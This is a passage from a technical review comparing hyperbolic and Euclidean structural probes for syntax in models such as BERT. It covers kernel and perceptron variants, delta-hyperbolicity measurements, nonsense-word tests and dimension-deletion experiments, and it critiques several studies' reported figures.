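| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

With the recurrent layer, the hyperbolic version leads by 5.7 points on context-free vectors. These vectors contain no information about sentence structure, so the recurrent layer must do the parsing. A hyperbolic probe can therefore have an advantage that doesn't come from syntax in the activations.

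The curved distance may not be the only cause, because the hyperbolic recurrent probe also multiplies the recurrent layer's outputs by the matrix $Q$ before measuring distances, while the Euclidean one measures distances between the outputs directly. In the original probe $Q$ is redundant, because it follows another matrix. In the recurrent probe it isn't, because a standard recurrent layer of this type keeps every output between −1 and 1, and $Q$ can rescale and mix these numbers. The 5.7 points come from the probe in either case, whether the matrix or the curvature produces them.

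The advantage also isn't consistent. It disappears on word positions and on ELMo's first layer, but is 7.5 points on BERT. The Euclidean probe may have trained badly on BERT, where its score looks suspiciously low. That score is 8.5 points below the one on ELMo's first layer, although BERT does better without the recurrent layer, and it is no higher than the score of a plain linear probe trained on distances alone.

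With joint training and no recurrent layer, the hyperbolic probe scores 1.7 points higher than the Euclidean one on word positions. It scored about 3 points lower when the two probes learned distances alone, so whether it gains on baselines depends on the training set-up. Its 4.4-point lead on BERT is larger, so word position can't explain all of it. But without repeated runs, a difference of 2 or 3 points is hard to interpret.

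### A probe with a different kernel

White and colleagues kept the single matrix but changed the distance formula. They start from a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that measures the similarity of two vectors. Every suitable kernel defines a distance:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=\kappa(h_i,h_i)-2\kappa(h_i,h_j)+\kappa(h_j,h_j).$$

The best results came from the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$\kappa(h_i,h_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

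where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A vector's similarity to itself is 1, so the squared distance is $2-2\kappa(h_i,h_j)$. The kernel adds no trainable parameters.

They tested it on the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages, with at most 12,000 sentences each:

| Language | UUAS (%), linear | UUAS (%), RBF | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
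|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

UUAS rose significantly in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points. A polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

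Their explanation is that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention. Attention weights depend on $\exp(a^\top b/\sqrt{d})$, where $a$ and $b$ are transformed versions of two words' vectors and $d$ is their dimension. If $a$ and $b$ both have length 1, then $\|a-b\|^2=2-2a^\top b$. With $\sigma^2=\sqrt d$, the kernel becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)=e^{-1/\sqrt d}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a^\top b}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

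which is the attention weight times a constant. BERT could then use the same similarity to attend to syntactically close words. The match is only rough, because attention transforms its two vectors with different matrices and doesn't fix their lengths. The last layer also doesn't feed into any attention module, although White and colleagues argue that it should resemble the earlier layers that do.

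However, the gain in UUAS doesn't require non-linear encoding. The RBF distance always increases with $\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$, so a linear probe and an RBF probe with the same matrix $B$ rank all word pairs in the same order. UUAS and distance correlation depend only on this order. A linear probe could therefore match every score in the RBF columns by using the RBF probe's matrix, apart from ties caused by rounding. The kernel must have helped training find a matrix that gives a higher UUAS.

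The squared RBF distance can't exceed 2, so the probe can match the target of 1 for linked words but can't match any target above 2. Training pushes unlinked words apart, but less strongly as they separate, so in effect the probe learns to distinguish near pairs from far ones. White and colleagues suggest that the limit and the weakening push may explain why the kernel improves UUAS more than it improves distance correlation.

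### The same distance with a different loss

Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed the training objective openly. Their parser-trained map has the structural probe's matrix and distance but the loss of a structured perceptron:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{(i,j)\in T}d(i,j)-\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'}d(i,j).$$

Here $T$ is the true tree and $T'$ ranges over all trees on the same words. The loss is zero when no other tree is shorter than the true one.

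The invented probes A and B for "The cat chased mice yesterday" show how the perceptron loss differs from the structural probe's loss. Under probe A, the true tree's edges add up to 5.1 and the shortest tree's add up to 4.8, so the perceptron loss is 0.3. Under probe B, the true tree is also the shortest, so the loss is 0. The structural probe's loss is the same for both, because the absolute errors over the ten word pairs add up to 2.8 in each case. Probe B's errors are concentrated on two distant pairs, so they lower the distance correlation without changing the shortest tree.

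In the nine-language comparison, the parser-trained map scored higher than the structural probe on UUAS in most languages but lower on distance correlation in all of them. A researcher who looked only at UUAS would conclude that the structural probe had missed much of BERT's English syntax, while distance correlation alone would suggest that the parser-trained map had missed it. Both maps use the same activations and distance formula, so neither difference in scores is evidence about BERT's geometry.

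A reviewer objected that the perceptron loss builds the tree constraint into training, making it impossible to ask whether the probe discovered trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into tables of distances. The same is true of the hyperbolic probe.

The hyperbolic probe's gain of four points in UUAS on BERT-base is within the range of gains from the kernel and the perceptron loss. The hyperbolic probe also raised the distance correlation, whereas the parser-trained map lowered it in every language and the RBF kernel lowered it in three of its six. The hyperbolic gain is therefore unlikely to come simply from a shift of emphasis from far pairs to near ones. But Chen and colleagues' non-linear Euclidean probes raised both scores too.

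### Why information can't choose a geometry

Pimentel and colleagues show why measuring the information about syntax in a model's activations, without depending on a particular probe, can't tell us how much syntax the model has learned. They assume that BERT never gives exactly the same activation to two different words in context. A sentence's activations then identify the sentence, so in principle they contain exactly as much information about its tree as the sentence itself. The same is true of any network that gives different inputs different activations, however little syntax it has learned.

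The argument also applies to geometry. The exponential map is invertible, so the points in the Poincaré ball contain the same information as the flat vectors, and any measure of information gives both the same value.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information. Their measurements show why. In theory, BERT's activations should give a probe at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's word vectors, which ignore context. But the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of eleven languages, because the probes had to learn from limited data.

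### Description length and model evidence

One way to measure ease of extraction is to count the bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes two such measures. The first counts the bits for the probe's weights and for the answers the probe fails to predict. The second, called online coding, sends the answers in blocks. Sender and receiver train the same probe on the blocks sent so far and use it to compress the next one, so a probe that learns from few examples produces a short message.

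Description length revealed memorisation that was not visible in the probe's accuracy. On ELMo's first layer, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits with the first measure. On the context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163.

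To use this for syntax trees, a distance probe would have to assign probabilities to trees. It could make a tree's probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{total predicted length})$, and the matrix-tree theorem gives the normalizing sum over all trees. A 20-word sentence has $20^{18}$ possible undirected trees, so sending one without a probe takes about 78 bits. Researchers could then compare how many bits each geometry saves and how many training sentences it needs to do so.

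Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a closely related quantity, Bayesian model evidence. It is the probability that a probe gives to the correct answers before training, averaged over all the weights its prior allows:

$$p(\text{answers}\mid h,P)=\int p(\text{answers}\mid f)\,p(f\mid h,P)\,df .$$

$P$ specifies the type of probe and its prior, and $f$ stands for the probe's outputs on the activations $h$. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to give the correct answers a high probability, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other possible answers.

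Immer and colleagues choose the probe with the highest evidence for each set of activations, instead of fixing one probe for all of them. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained ones. Linear probes were seldom the best choice for tasks on words and dependency edges, and even they could overfit. This weakens the case for treating the linear Euclidean probe as the neutral standard. But the edge task was to label a given pair of linked words, so the results don't directly concern tree distances.

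Bayesian model evidence could be used to compare the linear, non-linear and hyperbolic probes, and to select the curvature as well as the strength of regularisation. But it would still score the activations and the probe together, so a formula that suits trees would have high evidence whether or not BERT used the same geometry. It is more informative to measure how much the hyperbolic probe's advantage grows from a baseline with partial information to the trained model.

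### Is the curvature active at all?

A hyperbolic model may also do well without relying much on its curvature. In July 2026, *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* tested this on three families of image-text models: MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. Their designers used hyperbolic space so that general concepts could lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

The audit measures how much curvature stretches distances where the embeddings lie. With curvature $-c$, the stretch at hyperbolic distance $r$ from the centre is $\sinh(\sqrt c\,r)/(\sqrt c\,r)$, the square root of the earlier limit for squared distances. It reaches 1.10, the audit's 10% marker, when $\sqrt c\,r\approx0.76$. The largest stretch in any fully trained model was only 2.2%, so the hyperbolic models were almost flat in practice.

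Measuring the curvature alone would have been misleading. When the researchers lowered the minimum curvature the models were allowed to learn, HyCoCLIP-B's $c$ fell from 0.1 to about 0.009. Its embeddings moved outwards to compensate, so the stretch hardly changed, and its scores for retrieving images and captions rose slightly. The audit shows that good scores don't prove that curvature contributed. The models may still represent hierarchies, since flat space can represent those too.

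The same check works for a Poincaré probe. At every curvature, a word's hyperbolic distance from the centre is $\|w_i\|$, where $w_i=2QPh_i$. The quantity to report is therefore $\sqrt c\,\|w_i\|$, the length of the projected vector relative to the curvature.

The loss gives a lower limit for it. If the longest path in a sentence's tree has $D$ edges, a perfect fit puts the two words at its ends $\sqrt D$ apart. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them must lie at least $\sqrt D/2$ from the centre. The minimum stretch at that word is then:

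| Longest path in the tree | Distance from centre, at least | Stretch at curvature −1 | Stretch at curvature −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 edges | 0.87 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 8 edges | 1.41 | 37% | 3.4% |
| 15 edges | 1.94 | 75% | 6.4% |

A probe with curvature −1 that fits the distances well can't be almost flat in the way the audited models are. The longest path in "The cat chased mice yesterday" is three edges, which is enough to put at least one word past the 10% marker. With curvature −0.1, the longest path would need 24 edges to guarantee this. The two-dimensional probe's UUAS jumps at −0.1, but Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths of the projected vectors, which would show whether curvature contributed to the jump.

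An active curvature doesn't show that BERT is hyperbolic, however, because the loss fixes the scale of the projected vectors.

Researchers could also test directly what the curvature contributes once the probe is trained, by keeping the matrix and replacing the hyperbolic distances with the flat distances $\|w_i-w_j\|^2$. If the spanning trees stayed the same, the curvature would have helped only by guiding training, as the RBF kernel did. If UUAS fell, they could continue training from this matrix with the flat distance, to see whether a linear probe can reach the hyperbolic probe's score from a better starting point.

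### A matched comparison

No published experiment compares the geometries on syntax with everything else equal. Chen and colleagues came closest by varying the curvature of their probe. Its scores returned to Euclidean levels as the curvature neared zero, so a software difference is less likely to explain the gain. But they didn't repeat the test on baselines or report the variation between runs.

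The rank-64 Euclidean probes that Vigneaux and colleagues trained in 2026 would be a good starting point. A matched study would extract the activations once and train every probe with the same sentences, matrices, optimiser, starting weights and order of training examples. The best flat control may be the hyperbolic code run with a curvature very close to zero, because that also keeps the software the same. The same learning rate can suit one distance but not the other, so the search for a good rate should be equally thorough for each probe.

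Each comparison also needs several random seeds. In the vision-language audit, a test for hierarchy gave positive results in some newly trained models, but no condition with three seeds gave positive results in every run. Researchers could pair the seeds and report the difference between the two geometries for each run, instead of comparing two best scores.

The same probes, plus a non-linear Euclidean probe, should then be run on the trained model, an untrained copy and word positions. A gain that appeared on all three would come from the probe. If a gain appeared only on the trained model, and the non-linear Euclidean probe didn't produce it too, the case that it came from BERT's own geometry would be much stronger.

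Even then, a hyperbolic probe might be better at recovering noisy trees of any kind. Researchers could test this on artificial activations, whose geometry is known. They could place the words of each sentence with Coenen and colleagues' random branch embedding, which is flat by construction, and add noise until the Euclidean probe recovers about as many edges as it does from BERT. If the hyperbolic probe still recovered more edges, its advantage on BERT would not be evidence that BERT's syntax is curved.

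## Does evidence beyond probe scores favour one geometry?

Evidence beyond probe scores does not so far favour one geometry. Researchers have measured how tree-like activations are without training a probe, tested probes on specially built sentences, and removed the dimensions a probe had found to see whether the model got worse. These experiments give evidence about whether models represent tree structure and whether they use it, but hardly any compare hyperbolic with Euclidean distance.

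### Delta-hyperbolicity on four points

Delta-hyperbolicity measures how far a set of distances departs from those of a tree. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add up the distances within the two pairs, and call the three sums $S_1\le S_2\le S_3$. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, define the value for the four points as

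$$\delta=\frac{S_3-S_2}{2}.$$

A set's value is the largest value among all its groups of four points. The table compares four words from "The cat chased mice yesterday", using their tree distances, with the corners A, B, C and D of a flat square whose sides have length 1.

| Words | Sum | Corners | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the–cat and mice–yesterday | 1 + 2 = 3 | AB and CD | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| the–mice and cat–yesterday | 3 + 2 = 5 | BC and DA | 1 + 1 = 2 |
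| the–yesterday and cat–mice | 3 + 2 = 5 | AC and BD | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |
| **δ** | **0** | | **0.41** |

In the tree, both of the larger sums include the edge between "cat" and "chased" twice, so they are equal. The two largest sums are equal for any four points in any tree. In the square, the diagonals need not share a segment with the sides, so the two largest sums need not be equal.

Doubling all distances doubles δ, so researchers divide it by the diameter $D$, the largest distance in the set. The usual formula is $2\delta/D$, according to *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026).

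### A survey of ten models, and a ceiling it breaks

In September 2026, Zhichao Yang, Yuanze Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this measure to ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the activations of all the tokens in a prompt at one layer, sampled 2,000 groups of four, and repeated this for every layer and 2,748 prompts. The prompts were maths problems, programming tasks, ambiguous pronouns and factual questions. These are the median values for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0 would be a perfect tree:

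| Prompts | Token embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Facts (TruthfulQA) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

In every model, the middle layers were less tree-like than the final layer. Zhichao Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers must represent many kinds of relation at once, which no single tree can fit. If so, it would be hard to explain why the hyperbolic probe works best in BERT's middle layers.

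But the numbers can't be right as defined. The survey's stated formula is $\delta/D$, without the factor of 2, and this can never exceed 0.5. By the triangle inequality, each of the two distances in $S_3$ is at most as long as either of the two detours through the other points. Adding up these four inequalities gives $S_3\le S_1+S_2$, so $S_2$ is at least half of $S_3$ and

$$\delta\le\frac{S_3}{4}\le\frac{2D}{4}=\frac D2 .$$

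The survey uses Euclidean distances, for which the ceiling is lower still. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two distances in $S_3$, and let $a,c$ and $b,d$ be the pairs in the other two sums. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in flat space, says that $pq\le ac+bd$. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so neither $ac$ nor $bd$ can exceed $S_2^2/4$. Therefore

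$$pq\le\frac{S_2^2}{2},\qquad S_2\ge\sqrt{2pq},\qquad \delta\le\frac{p+q-\sqrt{2pq}}{2}.$$

When $p=q=D$, the last expression equals $0.293\,D$, and the triangle inequality rules out a higher value when $p$ or $q$ is shorter. The square reaches this maximum, since 0.414/1.414 = 0.293.

Every median and lower quartile in the survey's tables is above 0.293, and the lowest is 0.296. A missing factor of 2 would explain some of the final-layer values, because the ceiling for $2\delta/D$ is 0.586, but it wouldn't explain the plateau at 0.995. Reversing the scale doesn't explain the values either, because the 0.310 in the table would become 0.690. Zhichao Yang and colleagues treat 1 as the natural upper end of their scale and don't explain how Euclidean distances could reach it. They also don't say whether they took the largest or the average value of the 2,000 groups, but the ceiling applies to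 both.

One possible cause is rounding. If errors in the computed distances break the triangle inequality, $\delta/D$ can rise as high as 1. This would be most likely in the middle layers, where many language models give the first token of a prompt an activation with an extremely large norm. With exact arithmetic, such an outlier should push $\delta/D$ close to 0, because $D$ becomes huge while the differences between the sums stay small. The true pattern across layers could therefore be the reverse of the reported one.

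The survey's comparisons between models might still hold if the same distortion affected all of them. For example, programming prompts were much more tree-like in the version of Qwen trained on code (0.438) than in the base model (0.676), and the gap remained when the researchers used cosine distances on generated code. But until someone recomputes the values, the survey is not evidence for or against tree structure at any layer. Its prompts also don't come with dependency trees, so even correct values would measure general tree-likeness, not syntax.

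### Token embeddings look like a tree, but so do random vectors

Menglin Yang and colleagues got much lower values in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025). They measured $2\delta/D$ on the token embeddings of three LLaMA models and Gemma-7B, using maths word problems. The averages were between 0.06 and 0.12, so they conclude that the embeddings have a strong tree-like structure.

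That structure can't be the syntax of the sentence. Token embeddings are the vectors a model looks up before its first layer, so shuffling the words of a prompt destroys the syntax tree but leaves the same set of vectors, and therefore the same value.

The low values may not reveal a hierarchy either. Independent random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly the same distance apart, so the three sums are nearly equal and δ is close to 0. Equal distances fit a star-shaped tree, with every point at the end of its own branch, but this tree contains no information. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-7B's embeddings, a rough calculation for normally distributed vectors gives a $2\delta/D$ of about 0.01 for an average group of four, and several times that for the worst group in a prompt. Gilbert and Yim study random points of this kind because a data set can look almost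 hyperbolic without being so.

The reference values in the paper make the embeddings look more unusual than they are. They include 0.99 for a sphere, which is only possible with distances measured along the surface. With straight-line distances, as used for the embeddings, no arrangement of points can exceed 0.586. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (2024), also lists 0.14 for points in hyperbolic space, which is higher than the value for any of the embeddings.

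Menglin Yang and colleagues' second argument is that frequent words such as "to" and "that" have shorter embeddings than rarer words such as "dog" and "banana". In LLaMA3-8B, the average length is 0.353 for a group of function words and 0.569 for a group of specific words. They read this as a hierarchy with general words near the centre. A dependency tree often has the opposite order, with frequent words farther from the root. In "The cat chased mice yesterday", for example, the deepest word is "the", which is among the most frequent words in English.

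The workshop paper also measured the final layer, where activations do contain context, and found values between 0.23 and 0.34. By this measure, the final layers were less tree-like than the token embeddings, whereas the survey found the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B on three of its four sets of prompts. The workshop paper also reports 0.23 to 0.26 for LLaMA3-8B's final layer, or 0.12 to 0.13 without the factor of 2, while the survey reports 0.405 to 0.448 for the instruction-tuned version. The prompts differ, but a threefold gap is another reason to doubt the survey's scale.

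The group used its measurements to motivate HypLoRA, a fine-tuning method that computes small corrections to a model's activations in hyperbolic space. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 88.3% on arithmetic with HypLoRA, compared with 80.8% with LoRA, the ordinary flat method. HypLoRA is designed to avoid the cancellation that makes the Poincaré probe's second matrix redundant. The workshop paper also tested a version in which this cancellation does occur, leaving little more than ordinary LoRA with a rescaling step. That version raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on one set of problems only from 29.9% to 30.5%, while the full method reached 32.6%. The gain therefore depends on the non-linear step. But a flat adapter with a similar non-linear step might do as well, as non-linear Euclidean probes matched the hyperbolic probe on BERT.

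### A tree can hide in a few dimensions

Even a correct measurement on whole activations could easily miss a syntax tree. A probe measures distance only along the dimensions its matrix selects, whereas the distance between whole vectors also includes everything else the model stores about a word.

Suppose the activations for "The cat chased mice yesterday" contain the exact squared-distance embedding in four dimensions, and the remaining dimensions add 50 to the squared distance between any two words. Words one edge apart are $\sqrt{51}=7.14$ from each other, and words three edges apart are $\sqrt{53}=7.28$ from each other. All the distances are within 2% of each other, so δ is almost 0, but it would be almost 0 for any other tree too. If the remaining dimensions instead put "the", "cat", "mice" and "yesterday" at the corners of a very large square, $\delta/D$ rises to nearly 0.29. In both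 cases, a linear probe that selects those four dimensions recovers the tree perfectly.

The measure also relies on the distances themselves matching the tree, whereas structural probes match squared distances to it. In a perfect squared-distance embedding, the words "the", "cat", "chased" and "mice" form a chain with ordinary distances of 1, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$. Their δ is 0.05, but it would be 0 with squared distances. The effect is small, but researchers testing for this kind of embedding should square the distances first.

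Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the structural probe with spanning trees built from distances between raw activations, without a trained matrix. The probe recovered syntax far more accurately overall. In their constructed sentences, raw activations matched the probe only on the innermost clause of nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat chases moves", probably because "cat" and "chases" are adjacent.

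### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe can also get edges right by using word meanings. Cats chase mice, so a probe could link "chased" and "mice" without using the grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed this clue by testing probes on nonsense "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem.

They replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented words that look English, wherever they had one with the right part of speech and ending. This left the grammar and the correct trees unchanged. They trained the probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). The probes were the structural probe, scored by distance correlation, and the parser-trained map from the nine-language comparison, scored by UUAS.

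The parser-trained map lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. On BERT it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline of context-free word vectors combined with word positions. The structural probe's results were worse. Its strongest baseline ignored the words and always predicted the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, below even the left-to-right chain's 0.584.

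Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the drop in performance may reflect a weakness of the probes, which weren't trained on invented words. It would be fairer to train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but there weren't enough invented words for that.

The hyperbolic probe's gain in distance correlation was about 0.03, more than a third of BERT's entire lead over a baseline that predicts only typical trees. A probe slightly better at predicting typical trees might gain as much. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only squared Euclidean distance. Running a trained hyperbolic probe on their nonsense sentences would show whether its advantage depends on the meaning of the words. It would not settle whether the advantage comes from predicting typical trees better, because the nonsense sentences have the same trees as the originals.

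### Adverbs, nested clauses and intervening nouns

The hyperbolic probe's gains were largest on long sentences and long edges, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that it is more sensitive to deep syntax. Length and depth tend to go together in ordinary text, but Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences that separate them. They used these sentences to test structural and polar probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, always checking the link between a subject and its verb.

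Inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases the distance between subject and verb without adding other nouns. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Chaining clauses, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", increases only depth, because every subject stands right before its verb. Accuracy fell with depth here too, although it recovered somewhat in the last clause.

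In the nested clauses of "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", is the deepest but also the closest together. The probes did best on this pair, so closeness mattered more than depth. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect this is because most linked words in the training data are neighbours.

A single noun between the subject and verb was enough to cause errors in the probes. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and it was wrong more often than right. Errors were somewhat less common with BERT-large, which reads in both directions. They were more common when the nouns matched in number, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb didn't agree with its subject. How predictable the words were made little difference. This need not conflict with the Jabberwocky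 results, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar vector, unlike an invented one.

Diego-Simón and colleagues didn't test a hyperbolic probe, though they call non-Euclidean probes a promising direction. Their sentences would be a good test of Chen and colleagues' interpretation. If the hyperbolic probe is better at deep syntax, its lead over the Euclidean probe should grow as clauses are chained, but if it is only less biased towards neighbouring words, its lead should grow with the number of adverbs.

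The sentences with an intervening noun would be even more informative, because the hyperbolic formula by itself should make a probe less accurate on them. Suppose a probe places "moves", the root, at the centre. Curvature then leaves the distance from "moves" to "cat" unchanged but increases the distance from "mouse" to "cat", the correct edge. With the same matrix, a hyperbolic probe would therefore link "cat" to "moves" at least as often as a Euclidean one. If a trained hyperbolic probe still made fewer errors with intervening nouns than a Euclidean one, a built-in preference for heads near the root could not be the reason.

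### Removing what the probe finds

None of these tests show whether a model uses the structure a probe recovers. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes to find that out. Dawes and colleagues did this with their H-probes, but for trees in a reasoning task rather than syntax trees.

They gave models a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. They reduced the activations to their ten largest principal components and trained a probe whose unsquared Euclidean distance matched the distance in the tree. A second probe found a direction for depth. They then deleted the dimensions of both probes from the activations while the models solved the problem again.

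On the path-finding task, deleting these six dimensions lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy about as much as deleting the six largest principal components of its whole chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, another language model judged which reasoning steps depended on which, and the probes learned distances in the resulting graph. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on problems the model had originally solved.

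| Deleted from the activations | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random dimensions | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance dimensions | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

For the reasoning model, 5.49 and 2.75 points correspond to 20 and 10 problems out of 364. Differences of this size may be noise, since deleting the depth direction as well did less damage than deleting the distance dimensions alone. The chat model's loss of 103 problems out of 305, compared with 19, is far too large to be noise. Dawes and colleagues attribute it to the model being more fragile, not to it representing hierarchy better.

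The random dimensions are also a weak control. The probe's dimensions come from the ten components that hold about 90% of the variation in most layers, whereas a few random directions out of thousands hold almost none. Deleting the probe's dimensions therefore removes much more of the activation, whether or not those dimensions have anything to do with a tree. On GSM8K the distance probe's correlation was below 0.3 for both models, so most of what was removed was probably unrelated to a tree. Random directions chosen within the same ten components would be a stricter control.

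The results on HiBench, a collection of tasks about hierarchies, were mixed. The models had to find the common ancestor of two nodes in 82 questions, and the reasoning model got 33 right. After the probe's dimensions were deleted, it still got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after random deletion. But it also got 16 questions right that it had previously got wrong, so the deletion changed its answers but left its total at 33.

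Dawes and colleagues list further limits: their trees were small, they chose the best layer without a separate set of examples, and changing one structure may disturb others correlated with it. They also found that a probe on 50 principal components fitted the distances much better than one on ten, but deleting its dimensions affected the model's output less. A hyperbolic probe may therefore score higher than a Euclidean one without being closer to what the model uses.

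### What an intervention would have to show

Dawes and colleagues report no results for hyperbolic probes, but they mention that these needed at least 6,000 training steps, four times as many as their Euclidean probes, and were more sensitive to the training settings. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* used hyperbolic probes to change activations, but those probes predicted uncertainty, not a tree.

Deleting dimensions can't show which geometry the model uses. The Poincaré probe amounts to a single matrix followed by a fixed distance formula, so the dimensions it uses form an ordinary flat subspace. If a Euclidean probe found the same subspace, deleting it would have the same effect. If the two probes found different subspaces, the experiment would show which one mattered more to the model, but not which distance the model used inside it.

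Adding the same vector to every word's representation in a sentence could test which geometry fits BERT better, because it changes the hyperbolic distances between words but leaves the Euclidean distances, and so the Euclidean tree, unchanged. Researchers could mask the verb in "The mouse by the cats moves", have BERT predict "moves" or "move", and look for shifts that change the verb's subject in the hyperbolic tree. If BERT's prediction changed to match the new subject, while equally large shifts that preserved the hyperbolic tree had little effect, the prediction would depend on something that hyperbolic distance captures and Euclidean distance misses. A change in the prediction alone would not show this, because attention depends on the vectors themselves and not only on the differences between them.

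The orthogonal probe rests on the claim that different structures occupy different dimensions, so deleting dimensions is the right kind of test. Deleting those it assigns to syntactic distance in BERT-large should harm the model's grammar but not its ability to classify a cat as a mammal, and deleting those for WordNet should do the reverse. As a control, the test would also have to delete other dimensions that hold as much variation. To rule out that the WordNet dimensions merely identify words, it should also check whether BERT can still distinguish a cat from a mouse once it can no longer classify either.
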